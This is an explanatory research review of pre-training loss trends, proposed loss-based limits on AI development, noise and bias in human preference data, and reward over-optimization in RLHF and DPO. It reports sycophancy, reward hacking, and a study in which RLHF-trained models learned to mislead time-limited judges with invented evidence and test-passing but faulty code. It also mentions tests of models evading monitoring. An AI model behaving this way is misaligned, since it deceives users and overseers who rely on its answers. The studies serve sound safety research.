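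### Pre-training has picked up again

Pre-training still matters, and the main evidence is the loss figures that Pachocki published. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

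Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and developers have been putting more code into their training data, so a model could improve on this test without improving as much at predicting other text. Ivanov's data are evidence against this as a general explanation. He measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the results rose and fell together so closely that it made little difference which one he used. But his models were open ones, and OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than theirs.

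Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also doubts Ord's explanation but raises two other problems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. Loss is averaged per token, so if a new tokenizer cuts a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token covers more text and an equally good model's loss rises by 11%. Without a correction, this change would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later drop look steeper by comparison.

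A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had stopped making progress on pre-training. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then solved the problem. The curve bends around March 2026, the time of a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

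Anthropic's loss curve fits this reading. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is much less obvious, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If gw is right, OpenAI invested heavily in post-training mainly because it faced an obstacle elsewhere, and post-training's merits had little to do with it. Epoch AI's forecast that OpenAI would return to larger training runs after GPT-5 also looks sound, although better methods can lower loss as well as more compute can.

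The capability indexes kept by Epoch AI and METR show no bend in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. OpenAI's models may have improved during 2024 and 2025 mostly by gaining more from writing extra tokens before they answer, and during 2026 mostly by predicting better. An index that lets models write as much as they like would then reflect both kinds of improvement and show steady progress throughout.

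### How much can one attempt teach?

Ord has also made the best-known case that progress from post-training by reinforcement learning will slow. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn from the same amount of computing in each stage. In pre-training, the model predicts each token and can learn from the correct one. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write thousands or millions of tokens before receiving a single bit of information. Ord concludes that moving from pre-training to this kind of reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

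A calculation shows where such numbers come from. A loss of 0.76, about what OpenAI's models had reached by 2026, equals 1.1 bits per token, the most a model could still learn from each token of the test text. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. Sixteen attempts at a software task, with two million tokens each, therefore yield at most 16 bits, while the same number of tokens in pre-training could provide around 35 million.

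*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a second essay by Ord, draws on OpenAI's charts of how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used in reinforcement learning and with the compute used in answering. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from answering compute would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord combined this with estimates of how much pre-training improves models and concluded that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would require about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He thought developers had already made one such increase while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning, but that a second would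 multiply the total cost by a million.

The comparison of bits is the weaker half of this argument. Much of the information in a web page is useless, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, whereas the one bit at the end of a rollout shows whether the model did the task. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt, for instance by rewarding the share of tests that a program passes. Distillation reduces the problem further, since only the specialist models have to learn from sparse rewards. A student model that reads a 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 sets of probabilities from its teacher, instead of the single score it would get from reinforcement learning.

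Ord's argument about cost is harder to answer. It is compatible with Epoch AI's claim that tripling post-training was worth at least as much as tripling pre-training, because that claim describes the early period when post-training was cheap, and Epoch AI agreed that this period would end. But Ord took his slope from one model, one competition and the first generation of methods. Ivanov's open models were still gaining 6.9 points a year at equal loss up to July 2026, well after Ord wrote. Developers may have spent heavily for those points or found more efficient methods, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

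### Should limits on AI count pre-training alone?

What drives AI progress became a practical question when Pachocki proposed using loss to slow it down. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next leap in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, with the advances in pre-training conceivable as soon as 2027.

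Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. In the table of models, a cap set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. And a cap on pre-training alone would encourage them to start from smaller base models and apply heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". He would instead track a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

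Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had named advances outside pre-training as a weakness of his own proposal, and he never asked for limits based on loss alone. Kaplan's warning about danger is a prediction about how companies would respond to such a cap, which nobody has tried yet.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, develop the objections further but still favor the limit. They point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable, so auditors would have to look for subtler versions of this trick. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance quickly when the limit was lifted. Today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher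 better than any human. Yet they think a flawed limit would slow progress somewhat and give the industry a standard to improve. Ivanov's estimate suggests that, if his open models are any guide, freezing the loss would at most halve the rate of progress, with the remaining progress coming from post-training.

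## What do human preference judgments measure?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and some preferences they share, such as for long and confident answers, have little to do with quality.

### How often do judges agree?

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired for testing agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Anthropic trained an assistant in the same year, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. Anthropic also let the crowdworkers apply their own idea of helpfulness, while OpenAI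 gave its labelers detailed instructions.

Agreement rates in newer studies are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. In *ReFigBench* (2026), annotators compared scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt as PowerPoint slides, and they agreed on 59.1% of 154 pairs.

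Low agreement rates between human judges can partly reflect ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five people judge 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie while the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that each judge picks it with probability p, and that judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

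p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one-half is p = 0.84, so each judge is right about 84% of the time. Other agreement rates give other accuracies:

| How often two judges agree | How often one judge is right | How often a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 71% | 80% |
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |

These accuracies limit the score a reward model can get. At 73% agreement, a perfect reward model would match only 84% of individual labels, because the other 16% are wrong. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of labels from the labelers whose choices it was trained on, and 69.6% from other labelers. If its errors were independent of the labelers' errors, the 72.4% score would mean it picked the better answer about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a single labeler.

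*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels. Under the assumptions used here, that ceiling is too low, because a perfect model would match about 83% of one expert's labels, and more if the test used the majority label of three experts.

Independent mistakes are less harmful because they average out over enough comparisons, although they make the better answer's lead look smaller than it is. The calculation fails if judges share a bias. Two people who always choose the longer answer, for example, will agree even when the shorter one is better. It also fails if people want different things, since no single answer is then better for everyone.

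### Asking the same person twice

Even one person's choices vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they picked it again in 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some judgments do not express a preference at all. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a second dataset, annotators scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

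The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But an annotator can make the same mistake consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Narrower questions can raise agreement between annotators. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Developers can also discard weak preferences, as Anthropic did in 2022 with comparisons that got the weakest rating on its scale. This removes noise but also removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally good.

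### Length

RLHF tends to make answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and artificially generated preferences between chat replies. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

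They then grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total for general questions, 27% for chat and 53% for technical questions. For the general questions, nearly all the rest came from longer answers.

In a further test, they replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length and ignored everything else. The resulting models did about as well against the starting model as those from normal RLHF:

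| Type of data | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Chat | 63% | 64% |

Language models judged these answers in place of human annotators, and they may favor long answers too, but length can't explain the whole result. On general questions, the model rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding or repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

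The labelers only slightly preferred longer answers, but length strongly affected the reward models' scores. When the researchers balanced the general-question data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Adding artificial training pairs worked better, cutting the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy held at 62.5%.

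Developers can also correct for length when they test a model. Lambert writes in *Beyond “Just Style”* that two automatic tests of chat models, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now adjust their scores for length. He also points out that many users like longer answers because they seem more thorough, and sometimes they are. A developer who removes every effect of length may also remove some real quality.

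### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for mistakes. The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves:

| Requested tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
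|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts are not fully neutral. A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly (0.68) with ratings of overall quality.

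A reward model can learn the same weakness. Anthropic's reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of the US electoral college much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. Anthropic's crowdworkers also often chose answers with broken links, which they could have discovered with a single click.

Asking about factual accuracy separately from overall quality only partly helps. Hosking and colleagues did this, and tone still biased the results. Someone has to check the facts, which takes much longer than choosing between two texts.

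### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether preference data rewards it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

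The researchers also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also did worse as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery.

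Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge the user's claim as well as the answers. They report a gap for each dataset, calculated as the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

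| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had also studied, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right. Chatbot Arena voters, who are members of the public judging their own conversations, strongly favored answers that agreed with them on moral and personal questions where they were wrong. Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values, slightly disfavored such answers.

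The results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery. But a model trained mostly on users who are right could still learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting more representative annotators and reweighting the data to include enough cases in which a good answer corrects the user. Another option is to have someone other than the prompt's author choose between the answers, an idea that Lambert, in *Preference Data*, traces to a question from OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. This is hard in a long conversation, where the person who wrote the prompt has to keep replying.

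### Familiar wording

People also seem to prefer text that reads the way they expect. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared equally correct answers. Annotators tended to favor the answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why this matters. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labelers' choices add alpha × log(starting probability) to each one's reward. The formula then becomes

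new probability = (starting probability)^(1 + alpha/beta) / Z

Suppose the more familiar of two answers starts with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. If alpha and beta are both 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the familiar answer's probability rises to 0.69. If beta is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 6 and the probability rises to 0.92. A slight preference for familiar answers, shared among labelers, can therefore make a model repeat the same few jokes or story openings. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the reward model has learned the labelers' preference correctly.

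Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The probabilities may add little, since a plain request for many answers worked about as well or better in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

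Either way, the model keeps much of its variety, but users need the right prompt to bring it out. Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the preference data or reward novelty as well as usefulness.

### More approval without more correct answers

If judges miss certain kinds of mistakes, training on their approval may teach a model to make those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming, where they could check the answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary PPO and did not design any part of the training to encourage deception.

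In the reading comprehension task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
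|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for its answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' simple tests but failed the full set.

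The time limits made the task harder than it would be for a careful expert, though many paid labelers also work quickly. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, not on human choices. The researchers chose those tests because their judges tended to check programs similarly. The programming result therefore shows what a model can learn from a shallow check, whether a person or a program does the checking.

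Wen and colleagues also tried a method that examines a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In earlier work it had been nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but in this study it did no better than chance. The remaining option is to improve the checking by giving judges more time, stronger tests or help.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

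Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better and ranks models by the votes. Lambert says people generally attribute the high scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models on Arena to a more fun, succinct and clever personality.

In April 2025, Meta tuned more openly for this audience with Llama 4. It advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Developers could not download this version. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

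Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the launch, and argued that companies able to run many private tests and publish only the best result had an unfair advantage. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any company could submit models for testing, so the system was not unfair to others if one company chose to submit more.

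A variant can score highest partly by luck. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant removes this advantage. But some variants really do please voters more, and new votes will confirm it. Votes alone can't show whether those variants are also more accurate or more useful.

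### Whose preferences are averaged?

Many disagreements between annotators are matters of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in the other dataset. In a sample of these disagreements, factual or other errors played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other, while length played a part in about four in ten. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and either answer could suit a particular reader.

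Standard reward models nevertheless scored one answer clearly higher when annotators disagreed about a pair, much as they did when everyone agreed. The researchers' alternative gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number and learns from every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. It was considerably better at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones.

The choice of annotators also affects the judgments. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's experts with its ordinary crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of these pairs. This didn't change the ranking of the six models in the data, because most of the differences canceled out, but Jha estimates that switching groups would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it is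 less protected from such differences than an average is.

Combining people's preferences can produce a cycle even if everyone judges perfectly. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can predict all three majorities correctly, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

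If labelers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model correctly predicts each answer's total number of wins. Each of the three answers wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall, and all three get the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, and its scores give RLHF no basis for changing the starting model's probabilities.

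The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compares A with C, the fit scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but two-thirds actually prefer C.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is judging or what they want the answer for. They showed that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, or in effect by their average win rate against all the alternatives.

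Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B-C-A. If A and B are the only answers compared, A comes first, by 60% to 40%. Adding C puts B ahead on average win rate, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons because everyone prefers it to C, while A wins 60%.

Pooling comparisons from different people can also hide how strongly each person feels. Many comparisons from one person would reveal this, because people choose more consistently when they care more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best possible average benefit to users and the average benefit a training method achieves.

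Suppose 60% of users value A over B by 3 units and 40% value B over A by 10. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 57% of comparisons overall. A reward model trained on these choices ranks A higher, even though B is better by 2.2 units on average. The second group's stronger preference has little extra effect because a gap of 3 units is already enough to make people choose their favorite 95% of the time.

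Distortion describes the worst case, and results on typical data may be much better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a follow-up paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Other methods don't use a single score. Nash learning, for example, looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the circular example, it would choose A, B and C with probability one-third each. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to methods that keep track of separate groups or adapt to individuals.

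Adapting a model to individual users would suit people who want shorter answers, but it can also make the model more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

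## Why can more optimization against a learned reward make a model worse?

Preference labels contain mistakes, and a reward model that learns from them adds mistakes of its own. A policy that trains against the reward model improves at first, because higher scores mostly go with better answers. If training continues too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

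Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns higher scores, but those scores no longer reflect what its developers want.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, but even there it rates some too high and others too low. Optimization favors answers that score high, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Stronger optimization finds more of the overrated answers.

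Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with mean zero and the same variance. If an answer scores 4, the best guess is that 2 points come from quality and 2 from error. In general, the share of a score expected to come from quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

Errors of this kind make progress look larger than it is, but they can't make quality fall, since each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality. Quality falls only when errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model scores longer answers higher, and the policy writes longer answers. At some point, extra length stops helping the reader but still raises the score. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat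 rare tokens the reward model happens to overrate.

The weight of the KL penalty, beta, determines how much such errors matter. Under the best policy, overrating an answer by one point makes it e^(1/beta) times more likely relative to the others, a factor that grows quickly as developers lower beta. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, and the loss results from this exponential factor.

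### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking the rise and fall of quality takes many judgments, which would be expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it called the gold reward model, as true quality. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

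They did this with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes which answers come out without changing the policy's parameters, and a larger n means stronger optimization. The KL distance of best-of-n from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

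One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The gold model was also imperfect, since it rated a later answer about potholes above the sponge.

Results for single prompts jumped around like this, but the averages were smooth. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small models' own scores kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL distance, these curves fit the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

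best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The number a describes the initial improvement, b describes how strongly the curve bends down, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

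Real RLHF also has a source of error that the experiment leaves out. People's labels can differ from what they want, as when labelers reward a confident tone, but the gold model's labels match its own scores by design.

### Where the peak lies

If a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the curve for reinforcement learning, for example, the slope is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = 1.5. Quality therefore peaks at d = 4.5, a KL distance of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. It returns to its starting level when 0.4 ln d = 1, at d = 12.2 or a KL distance of about 148, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before this training began.

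A small change in b moves the peak a long way:

| b | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |

Training to a KL distance of 106 produces the best possible model if b is 0.3, but a model 1.7 points worse than the starting model if b is 0.5. Stopping at 20 would capture about 80% of the best possible gain in either case, so it is safer to stop too early than too late.

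Outside such experiments, nobody knows a and b in advance. The learned score that developers see keeps rising past the peak, so to find the peak they need a separate measure, such as having people compare saved versions of the policy.

A second reward model is a cheaper way to check for over-optimization. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the language model and the other to test it. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first reward model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out that both reward models came from base models with the same pre-training data. They may have shared some errors, which would make the test understate the problem.

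A KL limit that works for one method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to pass it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed on summarization and safety tasks that best-of-n is more efficient. For a given KL distance, it came close to the highest reward mathematically possible, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short. But at the largest KL distances, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is too many for everyday use.

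### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models delay the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for reward models of every size, while b shrank steadily as the reward models grew. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

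More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule connecting the amount of data to the curves.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The highest gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95–96% when random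 noise had reversed a third of them. Growth in proportion to ln M fit almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse.

Their theory explains why growth is so slow. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

gain ≤ s × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL distance that the developer allows, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting policy raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain, and more optimization risks exploiting errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL distance by at most ln 10, or about 2.3.

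That makes labels an expensive way to postpone the peak. But Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy or use human labels, and developers can't simply plug their own numbers into the formula because PPO uses KL less efficiently.

### DPO has the same problem

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL distance grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well.

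With beta set to allow a large KL distance, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline first. Models trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one, declined less, and the largest declined little or not at all. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

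This happens because the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two equal probability, and two labelers compare those two and disagree. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy keeps the first two equally likely. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% give the same loss as 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has judged the third answer. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

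DPO's own training statistics don't reveal this problem. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the policy ranked pairs of answers. So developers who use DPO also need a separate test of quality.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits the damage only if very large errors in the learned reward are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model, while giving answers that are no better on average than that model's.

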